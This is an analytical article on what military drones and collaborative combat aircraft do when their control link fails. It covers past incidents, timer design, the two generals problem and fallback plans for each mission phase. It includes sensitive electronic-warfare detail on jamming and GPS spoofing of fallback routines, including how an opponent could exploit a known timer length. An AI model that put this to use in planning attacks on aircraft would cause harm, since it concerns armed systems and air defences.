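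An MQ-9 was lost on 12 November 2013 after its satellite and inertial navigation failed, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The failure left the autopilot without valid data on which way up the aircraft was, and the link dropped while the crew were turning the aircraft back. A stored route could not have helped, because the autopilot could not keep the aircraft level.

### Aircraft that strayed

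In the best-known failure, controllers lost command of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it crashed at about 5:30 a.m. Kabul time on 13 September 2009. According to the official US Air Force statement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, it was on course to leave Afghan airspace when a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area. Air & Space Magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* reports that an F-15E pilot used a Sidewinder missile, and that an Air Force spokesman said commanders gave the order only after exhausting every way of regaining control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* later reported from leaked Pentagon documents that the Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. None of these accounts describes the stored lost-link plan or explains why the aircraft didn't follow it.

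On 2 August 2010, a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link about 75 minutes after leaving Patuxent River, Maryland. In AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, a Navy officer says the stored program should have brought it straight back to the airfield to land. Instead it flew 23 miles (37 km) north-northwest into restricted airspace. It was about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

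The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. This took about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the military came close to sending fighters. The Navy told FlightGlobal that a software anomaly had let the aircraft depart from its program, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an operator's action contributed. The planners had assumed that the software would start the return whenever the link failed. It was reasonable to use a test flight to find out that it might not, but this flight was close to the country's most heavily protected airspace.

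In the third case, soldiers at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, lost contact with an RQ-7 Shadow, a small surveillance drone, on 31 January 2017. After a search failed, the Army wrongly concluded that it had probably crashed nearby, according to Army Times. On 9 February a hiker found it, missing a wing, in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado. It had flown about 600 miles, crossing mountain ranges at more than 12,000 feet. Fortune (2017) gives its normal range as 77 miles, but that is probably the range of its datalink, since it had enough fuel to fly much farther.

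Fortune adds that drones without a link typically circle until the ground crew reconnects. The Army did not say what this Shadow's stored plan was, and a Fort Huachuca spokeswoman told CBS News (*Missing Army Drone From Arizona Found In Colorado*) that the Army did not yet know why the aircraft had flown so far. Searchers should use a lost aircraft's remaining fuel to work out how far away it could be.

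### How often links fail

The accident reports describe link loss as routine but give no rate per flight hour. In the March 2016 case, the US Air Force investigator said downlink loss was too common to count as a significant contributing factor. The base in the May 2017 case often had interference even when technicians had separated the frequencies correctly.

These accident reports show ways the stored routine can fail, but no one can calculate from them how often it does. They cover aircraft that crashed, while an aircraft that circled for ten minutes and reconnected leaves no public report.

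### What air traffic controllers see and need

Controllers have to move other traffic away from an aircraft that nobody can direct. In 2016 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reserved transponder code 7400 for lost link. Controllers see "LLNK" or "LL" beside the aircraft on their screens, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, a copy of their instructions. They look up the aircraft's lost-link procedure in the document that authorises its flights, coordinate with others so that the aircraft can follow it and, when they can, tell a supervisor.

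A controller can't tell from the lost-link code (7400) alone where the aircraft will go, and not every aircraft can send it. The FAA (2023) allows for drones that use 7600, the radio-failure code, instead. Britain has adopted 7400, but Flightradar24 notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, has not yet recognised it.

*Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) tested how much warning controllers need. Ten working controllers each handled 14 simulated half-hour periods of high-altitude traffic near Oakland, California. In 12 of them, one drone lost its link and later turned onto a new route. The researchers varied how long controllers waited to learn the new route (one or four minutes), how soon afterwards the drone turned (two or four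 minutes) and how controllers received the route. In the other two, either no link failed or the drone stayed on its original route.

| How the route arrived | First entry in the computer | Final entry in the computer | Workload from the lost link (1–10) | Effectiveness of the method (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's pilot read it out | 105 s | 228 s | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| A supervisor handed over a paper copy | 43 s | 110 s | 5.4 | 5.6 |
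| The computer displayed it for approval | 58 s | 63 s | 3.5 | 8.8 |

The times are counted from when the controller received the route. When the pilot read the route aloud, controllers took nearly four minutes on average to finish entering it, so a drone that turned after two minutes was often on its new course before the computer had the correct route. The long gap between first and final entries suggests that controllers were correcting mistakes or entering the route in pieces. Even so, aircraft came too close to each other only three times in the study, and none of those cases involved the drone that had lost its link.

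Thompson and colleagues recommended that controllers receive the route within two minutes and that the drone not turn for at least four minutes after that. A CCA flying at 250 metres per second would cover 90 km in those six minutes, which may be acceptable over friendly territory but could take it past its target in combat. The sample was small, and the controllers knew the timings in advance. But they worked without the assistant who often sits beside them, which made the task harder than usual.

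The researchers also chose to have the drone leave its old route at a named point on the map, rather than a set number of minutes after the lost-link code appeared. With a set time, where the drone turns depends on when the link fails, so the controller may have to correct the route repeatedly and the operator can't be sure that the new course avoids restricted airspace.

A companion simulation, reported by Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019) in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, covered the busier airspace around airports. Five pairs of controllers, none of whom had handled drones before, worked through 12 lost-link scenarios and three ordinary ones. The researchers added the lost-link routes as notes to the published arrival and departure procedures that controllers already use for crewed aircraft.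 The controllers rated the procedures effective, and the researchers advised keeping them consistent within each airport.

In two of the scenarios, the drone's plan went out of date. Its operator had filed an arrival route to suit the forecast wind. After the link failed, the wind shifted and the airport reversed its landing direction, but the drone flew its stored route against the flow of traffic. The controllers could work around it because they knew what it would do.

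### Fixed routes in a formation

The main strength of a fixed routine is predictability, as it is for the rules that crewed aircraft follow when their radios fail. Searchers know where to look first, and a crew can send someone to where the aircraft should be circling. These benefits depend on everyone having the same version of the plan and on the aircraft still being able to fly it.

The lost-link routine does not take the mission into account. In May 2017, the MQ-9 flew away from a runway a few miles ahead because its next waypoint was elsewhere. The stored list of waypoints also contains nothing about other aircraft. On a solo patrol, controllers can move other traffic out of the way, but in a fighter formation the nearest traffic is the rest of the formation, which may have lost its own links at the same moment.

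Suppose that aircraft A and B, in the hypothetical flight at 14:20, both have a simple route home and start flying it immediately. A abandons its search and turns back towards the fighter. B starts about 40 km closer, so it reaches the first orbit roughly 160 seconds before A. If the planner gave both the same altitude, they will share that orbit with no link between them. Separate altitudes and routes that keep clear of the fighter would remove the collision risk. The planner may also have to drop the transponder code that signals a lost link to every radar in range, since an enemy could use it too.

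Those changes would make the return safer, but the action planned for 14:30 would still lose the aircraft's sensors and missiles. A second stored route that continued the mission would avoid this, but the aircraft would need a rule for choosing between the two routes, and the case for more adaptive behaviour starts from that need.

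## Deciding when the link counts as lost, including under deliberate jamming

Every fallback plan starts with a judgement that the link is lost. If the aircraft decides this too early, it abandons a useful task because of a brief fade, and if it waits too long, it flies on for kilometres with old orders. The pilot has to judge the same link from different evidence, so the pilot and the aircraft can reach different conclusions.

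### Interrupted or lost

Civil aviation rules distinguish an interrupted link from a lost one. In the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a draft that adopts the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules, an interruption begins when the link is unavailable, broken up, too slow or corrupted. The link counts as lost only when the interruption outlasts a set "decision time", which depends on the airspace and the operating conditions. For a CCA, the decision time is the lost-link timer.

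Definitions differ on when the timeout begins. The standards body ASTM (2022) defines "link timeout" as the time between validating the loss and starting the lost-link procedure, so a 30-second timeout is in addition to the seconds the system needs to detect and validate the loss.

A common way to monitor a link is a heartbeat, a short message that each end sends at a fixed interval, say once a second. If each heartbeat carries its own number, the time it was sent, and the number of the last heartbeat received from the other end, the two ends can recognise the following conditions.

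| Condition | What the fighter receives | What A receives | How they can disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Nothing | Nothing | Each timer starts from a different last message |
| Loss from fighter to A only | A's heartbeats, repeating an old number | Nothing | The pilot knows that A is cut off, but A can't tell whether anyone hears it |
| Loss from A to fighter only | Nothing | The fighter's heartbeats, repeating an old number | A knows that the pilot can't hear it, but the pilot can't tell whether orders arrive |
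| Delay | Heartbeats with old times | Heartbeats with old times | A may carry out an order that the pilot has given up on |
| Intermittent contact | Some heartbeats | Some heartbeats | A message that gets through restarts one timer and not the other |

Small drones in Ukraine often lose the link in only one direction. According to Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war*, interference with control links has not put Ukraine's small-drone fleet out of action, but the video feed back to the operator remains an acute weakness for both sides.

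Definitions differ on whether losing only the monitoring link counts as a lost link. ASTM includes the loss of either the control link or the monitoring link, whereas the MQ-9 starts its emergency mission only when the uplink fails. A CCA team has to choose one rule and brief it.

The aircraft can handle delayed messages by checking the time on each one. The Fijian draft requires information sent over the link to be stamped with Coordinated Universal Time. With these timestamps, the aircraft can ignore a heartbeat that is several seconds old instead of restarting its timer, and can discard an order whose time has passed.

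Intermittent contact is harder to handle because the two ends can declare the link lost at different times. Suppose both use a 30-second timer and last exchange messages at 14:20:00. At 14:20:25 a single heartbeat from the fighter reaches A and restarts its timer, but nothing reaches the fighter. The fighter declares the link lost at 14:20:30, while A's timer runs until 14:20:55. For 25 seconds, or 6.25 km of flight, the pilot believes that A has switched plans when it hasn't.

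A better rule is for A to restart its timer only if the heartbeat shows that the fighter has recently received a message from A. The heartbeat at 14:20:25 repeats an old number, so A ignores it and both timers run out together. This removes the worst cases, but one end always sends the last message without confirmation that it arrived.

### The coordinated attack problem

No exchange of messages, however well designed, would close that gap completely. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain why using the two generals' problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978 and which they call by another name.

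Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet, and neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may be captured.

In the two generals problem, one general sends "attack at dawn" and the other acknowledges it, but the second general cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived. A further acknowledgement would leave its own sender with the same doubt. The same problem arises when a pilot sends an order over a failing link.

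The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. With none, the west general has never heard of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now suppose that k messages are not enough, but that some scheme works with k + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the scheme guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must attack even if the last message never arrives. That message was therefore unnecessary, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. So no number of messages is enough, and any scheme that rules out a lone attack also rules out a joint one, even if every messenger gets through.

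Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to the need for "common knowledge". Each general must know of the attack, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels.

The generals can do better if they accept a small risk. If they sent three copies of an order, each with an independent 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing all three would be one in a thousand. But Halpern later noted in *A computer scientist looks at game theory* that the probability of delivery is often hard to state in the situations the puzzle represents. Under jamming, the losses may not be independent, because the same interference can block all three copies.

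A briefing avoids the problem because the proof assumes that the generals start without a plan. If they had agreed before parting that they would attack at dawn, they would not have needed a messenger. Halpern and Moses note that members of a system can share information they received before joining it, and that if they also share a clock, then at 5 o'clock it is common knowledge that it is 5 o'clock.

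If autonomous aircraft A is briefed to leave its search area at 14:30, that rule works with or without a link. A can also follow rules based on things that only it observes, such as its fuel or position, but the pilot can then only predict when it will act. An exception such as "unless the pilot tells it to stay" makes the plan depend on the link again. A pilot who sends "stay" and hears nothing can't tell whether A received the message and has to allow for both outcomes, so a plan should have few such exceptions.

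Real clocks never agree exactly, so Halpern and Moses also define a weaker condition in which everyone acts within a small interval of each other. That is enough for aircraft. An ordinary quartz watch that gains half a second a day gains less than a tenth of a second in a four-hour flight, an error of about 20 metres at 250 metres per second. Clocks set by satellite are a larger risk because false navigation signals can shift the time as well as the position, so each aircraft needs its own clock to check against.

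### Setting the timer

The length of the timer trades false alarms against distance flown on old orders. Suppose that ordinary dropouts start λ times an hour, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of τ seconds. The chance that a dropout lasts longer than T seconds is then exp(−T/τ). An aircraft that starts its fallback plan after T seconds of silence will start it unnecessarily this many times an hour:

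λ × exp(−T/τ)

The table uses six dropouts an hour with an average length of five seconds. These values are invented for the example.

| Timer (T) | False triggers per hour | Average flight time between false triggers | Distance flown before the plan starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.2 | 27 minutes | 1.25 km |
| 10 s | 0.8 | 74 minutes | 2.5 km |
| 20 s | 0.11 | 9 hours | 5 km |
| 30 s | 0.015 | 67 hours | 7.5 km |

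Every extra 11.5 seconds on the timer cuts the number of false triggers to a tenth. With a 30-second timer, a pilot with eight aircraft would see a false trigger about every eight hours of flying, even though the rate for one aircraft looks acceptable. The rate also depends heavily on τ. If dropouts lasted 10 seconds on average instead of five, the same timer would give 0.3 false triggers an hour, or 20 times as many. Planners therefore need measurements from their own radios, at the heights and distances they intend to fly.

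Some dangers can arise before the timer runs out. Aircraft B is only 20 seconds' flying from the fighter, so the two have to stay separated whether or not the link works. A CCA can also take small, reversible steps early. It might stop any turn towards another aircraft after five seconds of silence and try a second radio after ten, but leave its task only after 30.

Planned radio silence needs a different rule, since a timer that kept running would trigger the fallback plan every time. The team can instead agree on contact times, such as short transmissions at 14:25 and 14:27. A then ignores silence between contact times and declares the link lost only if it misses both transmissions.

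### Why jamming breaks the formula

If the lengths of link outages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five seconds, the expected wait for the link to return is still five seconds after 20 seconds of silence. Jamming, however, lasts for as long as the opponent chooses, so a long silence is evidence that it will continue.

Suppose an opponent also jams the link once in every ten flight hours, for 20 minutes on average. Jamming then causes about 11% of silences that reach 10 seconds, but about 87% of those that reach 30 seconds, because almost all ordinary dropouts have ended by then. A longer timer therefore reduces false alarms and better distinguishes jamming from ordinary dropouts. These percentages depend on the assumed jamming rate, which is a guess because the opponent is trying to be unpredictable.

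The formula also assumes that each aircraft's dropouts are independent. One jammer can cut off A and B together, and the whole team may then start its fallback plans at the same moment.

An opponent who learned the timer's length could trigger the fallback plan again and again by interrupting the link for slightly longer than that each time. Slightly shorter interruptions could leave the aircraft with almost no useful contact without the timer ever running out. Planners can guard against both by keeping the setting secret, changing it between missions, and adding a second test over a longer period. For example, A could also declare the link lost if fewer than half the expected heartbeats arrived in the past two minutes.

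Measuring the radio power at the receiver can provide further evidence. Strong noise without a readable message suggests jamming, while normal background noise suggests terrain, distance or a failed transmitter. The jamming may come from the aircraft's own side. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of Ukraine for the French institute Ifri, warns that jammers can interrupt friendly communications and collapse networks, and reports that units often have to coordinate jamming down to platoon level. An air team should know when and where its own side plans to jam, so it can treat those periods as planned silence.

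### When the opponent wants the fallback plan to start

If every CCA flies home when its link drops, an opponent can clear them from the sky by jamming alone. Whether the aircraft should go home at all depends on the phase of the mission and is part of choosing the fallback plan. When deciding what counts as a lost link, the team can at least make jamming harder to exploit by requiring a longer silence before any action that gives up the mission.

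Returning along a stored route is also risky, because an opponent who has watched several aircraft use it can place air defences beneath it. Planners can prepare several routes and change them daily, as long as friendly air defence crews have the current list.

An enemy can also target navigation, because satellite navigation signals are weak enough to jam. Once the link is lost, nobody can warn the aircraft that it is off course. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. They also describe a move towards spoofing, because newer Russian satellite navigation antennas make ordinary broadband jamming largely ineffective.

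The main defence is to compare independent sources of position. The KSE Institute (2025), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, lists inertial systems, triangulation from the ground and visual navigation among the methods that Ukrainian firms use where satellite signals fail. An inertial system calculates its position from its own measured accelerations, without any outside signal, so nobody can jam it. Its error grows with time, by roughly 1 to 2 km an hour in a good aircraft unit, or about 300 metres in ten minutes. If the satellite position suddenly differs from the inertial one by several kilometres, the aircraft should reject it. A false position that moves away slowly enough can pass this check, so the comparison limits the error but can't rule it out.

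### The dispute over the RQ-170

The best-known claim of such an attack concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy US surveillance drone that Iran displayed almost intact in December 2011. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. They then fed it false GPS signals, the engineer said, and it landed near Kashmar, 140 miles (225 km) inside Iran, as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said the two sites were at almost the same altitude, but the difference of a few metres had damaged the drone's underside.

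The account fits some of the known facts. US officials blamed a malfunction but could not explain how Iran had obtained the aircraft intact. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the newspaper that it was "certainly possible" to redirect a drone through its GPS, though not easy.

The claim, however, rests on one anonymous source from a government with an interest in making it. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted the story and reported that an unnamed US official called it "ludicrous". Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*, found that people with GPS expertise thought the method technically possible but would not bet on it. Even The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) cautioned that the description did not solve the mystery. Aeronautical engineers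 also objected that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation, in which case false GPS signals alone might not have been enough.

The public evidence doesn't settle what happened. A malfunction is possible, and so is an attack that differed from the engineer's description. Whatever happened, the alleged sequence shows a weakness that matters to planners, because losing the link starts a pre-programmed return flight that depends on a single source of position data.

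### Drones in Ukraine that carry on

The war in Ukraine provides much better evidence that losing a link need not end a task. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, many small attack drones now carry a camera and a computer that take over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often breaks the radio link. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, gives the example of the TFL-1, which can continue without its data link after a human has chosen the target.

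Autonomous navigation appears to make drones far more likely to engage their targets successfully. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a reason to favour their products, and it doesn't compare matched groups of drones. Still, optimistic reporting alone is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

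RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, says that by July 2026 Russian jamming had failed to keep pace with drones that guide themselves. It calls these drones "immune" to jamming, which is too strong because a drone that needs no link can still lose its satellite navigation. Horowitz and colleagues mention a Ukrainian sea drone that electronic warfare sent off course, leading to an explosion in a Romanian port. In CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, a developer warns that trees can confuse automatic targeting software and that it sometimes mistakes glints from puddles for vehicles, so operators double-check its choices.

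Another option is to replace the radio with a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. Kostiuk and colleagues give typical ranges of 10–25 km for Russian versions and note that the cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control. Such a cable would not suit a jet that manoeuvres with a fighter at 900 km/h.

Most of these drones fly one way, towards a target that a person has already picked, and work alone for a short final stretch. A CCA may have to work alone for hours, stay clear of friendly aircraft and come home. Kostiuk and colleagues found that units in Ukraine using Swarmer's coordination software usually fly three to eight drones at a time, and that frontline personnel remain cautious about larger groups, partly because jamming makes reliable communication hard to maintain. Self-guidance has made individual drones less dependent on a link, but teams still need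 a link or a plan that replaces it.

### Regaining contact

A restored link may last only a second, work in only one direction, or carry false messages from an opponent. In the March 2016 Predator crash, the aircraft left its emergency route as soon as the uplink returned, although its crew still couldn't see what it was doing. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) should therefore stay on its fallback plan until someone with authority orders a change.

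1. Both ends check that the messages are authentic and that heartbeats have passed in both directions for a set time, say 15 seconds.
2. A reports first. It gives its position, fuel and faults, the number of the plan it is flying, and when that plan began.
3. The flight lead confirms the current plan or orders another, with a new order number and a time at which the change takes effect.
4. A acknowledges the order and makes the change at the stated time.
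5. The lead checks A's position reports to see that it has changed course as expected.

Similarly, the Fijian draft allows a transfer of control between ground stations to begin only if the receiving station can confirm that its link is good enough. The check on A's course matters because the acknowledgement can be lost. Until the lead sees which plan A is flying, the other aircraft must stay clear of both routes.

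When plans conflict, the one A is flying stays in force until A accepts a valid order with a higher number. Orders sent before the break expire when A declares the link lost. Otherwise, a "turn left" order held in a relay's memory since 14:19 might reach A at 14:26 and send it across the fighter's path.

The team must also decide who may give the new order if the lead is missing. Software can choose a leader from whichever members are in contact, but jamming might split the team into two groups, each with its own leader. A fixed ranking of who has authority avoids this. If the lead and a ground station both reach A, A follows orders from whichever ranks higher. If only the ground station reaches A, the briefing must state whether that station can change the plan or only receive reports, since its operators may not know where the fighter is.

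Finally, the briefing can set a latest time for returning to the main plan. For the action at 14:30, the team might agree that after 14:27 A will not accept an order to rejoin the main plan, so if contact returns at 14:28, everyone knows that the fallback plan stands. If the lead sent an order at 14:26 and heard no acknowledgement, A's position reports over the next few minutes may show whether the order arrived. If no reports come through, the lead carries out the action without counting on A and keeps clear of both its possible routes.

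## Choosing the fallback plan for each phase of a mission

Once an aircraft declares the link lost, it needs a fallback plan to follow. It can return to base, hold and wait, rejoin its leader, continue its task until a set time, pass to another controller, or withdraw and end the flight. The planner has to choose separately for each phase and each aircraft, even though a single plan for the whole sortie would be easy to remember. The MQ-9 that flew away from its runway in May 2017 was following a plan that suited an earlier part of the flight.

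### What each option offers

Returning to base is the most predictable option and usually the most likely to save the aircraft. It also lets an opponent easily remove aircraft from the fight by cutting communications, and it needs a further plan in case the aircraft can't get home. In *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (2017), a small drone on its way back lands early if its battery won't last or its compass, barometer or satellite navigation fails. A jet needs a runway, so its planner has to name a second one.

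Holding gives the link time to recover. If the duration of jamming is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 minutes, the chance that it stops within T minutes is 1 − exp(−T/20), which is 22% for a five-minute hold and 58% for a 17.5-minute hold. But the aircraft burns fuel while it holds, and circling in one place makes it easy to track.

Rejoining brings the aircraft close enough for a weak radio signal or a visual signal to get through. The danger comes in the last few kilometres, when the pilot sees an approaching jet that can't identify itself by datalink. The CCA must also hold formation once it arrives. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported the first flight of several CCA in formation that November, using Shield AI's software.

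An aircraft that continues its task after losing its link denies the opponent an easy success. In *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023), an aircraft without a link follows its last objectives until it lands or the link returns. In combat those objectives may be out of date within minutes, so a fighter team needs to set a time when the aircraft stops following them.

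Control can pass to another controller only if that controller still has a link to the aircraft. Ending the flight is the last resort, as it is for the city drones in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021). Those drones hover during a temporary loss of outside services and return to base if communication is permanently lost. A drone that can steer but not navigate makes an emergency landing, or stops its engines and opens a parachute if landing is unsafe. For an armed jet, the planner would choose an empty area to end the flight in, preferably one where the opponent can't recover the wreck.

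A plan can also use several options in turn. In *DesCert* (2022), a work on designing software for certification, a small drone that receives no heartbeat signal for three seconds flies to a rally point, circles, and tries for five seconds to regain steady contact. If it succeeds, it finishes the mission; otherwise it goes home. After the third interruption it goes home anyway, because the link is clearly unreliable. These times are far too short for a fighter team, but the rule has every part a fallback plan needs: a trigger, an action, a place, a time limit and an exit.

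George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* notes that manufacturers and operators have used different lost-link procedures, which makes drones less predictable for air traffic controllers. A team flying two types of CCA would have the same difficulty unless one briefed plan covered both.

The software could instead choose among the options in flight, using what it knows about fuel and threats. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) draws on his experience as a CCA test pilot to discuss "machine behavior that is both correct and unexpected". Such behaviour may be welcome while the pilot can ask about it. Without a link, it leaves the pilot unsure where the aircraft is, which a briefing would have made clear. It is therefore safer to let the software choose only between briefed plans, using rules that the pilot can also apply.

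### Coordinating by plan and by feedback

Team members can settle beforehand who does what or adjust to one another as events unfold. *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2024) compared these approaches for an F-35 and an uncrewed wingman attacking air defences. The article, by researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, appeared in the journal *Human-Intelligent Systems Integration*.

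They described the enemy in two ways. Complexity is the number of radars, launchers and command posts and the connections between them. Dynamics is how fast the situation changes, for example as enemy fighters arrive. They then considered three ways to share the work:

- With levels of automation, the team fixes in advance how much of each task the machine does.
- With mixed initiative, whichever member is better placed takes on a subtask, after an exchange of messages.
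- With coactive design, each member keeps the others informed of its state and intentions, so that they can predict and direct it.

A fixed division of tasks works well against a simple, slow-changing enemy because planners can foresee what will need doing. Against a complex or fast-changing enemy, Stensrud and colleagues favoured the two methods that use feedback. Jamming is most likely to cut off feedback in those same conditions, so a team that has lost communications may have to rely on a plan in the situations where plans work least well.

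According to the article, a radio-silent wingman takes less of the pilot's attention but needs more programming before the flight. For fast-changing situations, the article suggests a set of playbooks to choose from. Stored fallback plans could serve as such a set. The article also notes that a pilot who delegates a whole subtask depends on the drone to finish it, whereas under mixed initiative the drone's contribution can be optional. For example, if the fighter can act at 14:30 without aircraft A's latest sensor picture, losing A makes the action harder but doesn't cancel it.

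The Mitchell Institute's *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* gives similar advice for whole air forces. Planners should decide deliberately how tightly units depend on one another, delegate authority in advance and keep plans simple.

Some feedback is still possible without a link. B's own sensors may show that the fighter has turned, and B can react if the briefing covered what the turn would mean.

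The article is a conceptual analysis supported by workshops with military officers, and the researchers called its results preliminary. They proposed an experiment to compare the methods under four combinations of complexity and dynamics. Until someone runs it, the article is more useful for deciding which questions to ask than for judging which method is best.

A later Norwegian study, *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), includes observations from real flights, though with small drones, during a five-day course in which operators managed up to three drones each. The fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost its link or ran low on battery, but the operators were unsure which sensors the drones would favour and which tasks they would continue. A briefing should therefore cover what a CCA stops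 doing as well as where it goes.

### When another controller can still reach the aircraft

An aircraft that has lost contact with a distant headquarters may still be able to communicate with a nearby fighter. Dahm's *Disconnected by Design* (Mitchell Institute, 2025) bases a proposal on this difference. Dahm expects China to attack long-range military links early in a war and then destroy the isolated aircraft one by one. He would organise the force into many small groups that can work without those links, each led by an advanced crewed aircraft such as an F-35.

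Headquarters would broadcast orders and intelligence into the area, and crews would receive them without replying. Aircraft in each group would exchange data at very low power, over short distances and with directional antennas. The fighter would pass orders on to its CCA. Air & Space Forces Magazine observed that this approach goes somewhat against the Pentagon's effort to connect everything.

A broadcast could also tell a CCA which stored plan to fly, such as "plan 3". Because the CCA would not reply to confirm receipt, the team would have to stay safe even if the CCA missed the message and flew a different plan.

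Dahm says that, with current technology, CCA still depend on connectivity and real-time collaboration, and only crewed aircraft can carry out broad orders while cut off. He also warns that opponents may learn to detect the low-power links. His examples include Israeli F-35s leading more than 200 aircraft and uncrewed systems against Iran in June 2025. These examples show that advanced fighters can lead mixed groups, but not that such a group can fight after losing its outside links. The proposal protects a CCA team against losing contact with headquarters, but the team still needs a fallback plan for losing the fighter.

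The choice of a second controller depends on the mission. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* (2024) weighs a pilot's ability to react quickly against a command centre's ability to concentrate forces across a campaign.

| Mission | Controller that CSIS favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter sweep or attack on air defences | Pilot | The situation changes suddenly |
| Defence against air and missile attack | Command centre or airborne control aircraft | Many ships, launchers and aircraft must work together |
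| Planned strikes on supply lines | Command centre | Target choice and timing span the campaign |
| Search for mobile ground targets | Pilot | Nobody knows the targets' positions beforehand |
| Close support of ground troops | Controller on the ground | That person sees the battle |

In one CSIS scenario, two F-35s lead four CCA each and meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight lead assigns the CCA a prepared task, to jam and harass the enemy, while the fighters pull back. If the link failed just after that order, nobody could tell the CCA to stop. Each prepared task therefore needs its own end time. The scenarios are fictional and assume that both sides can still support their forces from space, so they are little help in planning for a complete loss of communication.

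Few controllers may be available. According to D'Urso, the Air Force will at first pair CCA only with the F-22 and is considering other fighters for later. Janes reports that Shield AI demonstrated a hand-off of control with jet-powered target drones in August 2025. That hand-off used a working link, so it doesn't show that a second controller could take control of an aircraft after the first had lost contact with it.

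The briefing can rank the possibilities using PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). *The Tactical C2 Imperative* (Longstreet, 2026) applies PACE to military communications and proposes putting relays on refuelling tankers and cheap drones. For aircraft A, the primary controller might be its own fighter, the alternate another F-22, and the contingency a ground station reached through a tanker, with the stored fallback plan as the emergency level. Each step takes time, so the briefing has to specify how long A may look for a controller before it starts the stored plan.

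### Matching the plan to the phase and the role

If a CCA loses communications during transit over friendly territory, holding for a few minutes and then returning home usually does the least harm, because little depends on the CCA yet and air traffic controllers can move other aircraft out of its way. A CCA that nobody can reach shouldn't continue into defended airspace unless the team planned the silence.

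On the approach, turning back can be more dangerous than going on, because friendly aircraft may be following and a sudden turn could show the opponent that the jamming has worked. Continuing until a set time keeps the CCA where the others expect it.

During an engagement, pilots may have seconds to decide whether an approaching jet is hostile, so this is the worst time for a CCA to rejoin. The CCA can leave on the side away from the fighter and rejoin it after the fight. On the way home, the CCA has to follow the route, height and time in the special instructions. A recovery crew may also be able to take control of it, since it is now closer to a ground antenna and farther from enemy jammers.

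The phases should change at times or places that the CCA can recognise without a link. If the lead delays the 14:30 action by five minutes, the phase times in the plan must move too. Until A reports the new times, the lead should assume that A still has the old ones.

An aircraft's role affects how useful it remains after it loses communications. Stensrud and colleagues would give an uncrewed wingman much freedom in collecting sensor data and an equal part in jamming, but would keep the F-35 pilot in charge of target data and strikes because of the rules of engagement. A planner could use that division, with a decoy role added, to make the following initial choices.

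| Role | Usual fallback | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Continue to a set time, then go home | It can record what it finds, and its reports may still get through | It gathers a picture that nobody receives |
| Jammer | Continue to a set time, switch off, then withdraw | Other crews have planned around its cover | It blocks friendly radios, including its own link |
| Missile carrier | Rejoin or withdraw | It can't receive new consent to fire | It is armed and nobody can recall it |
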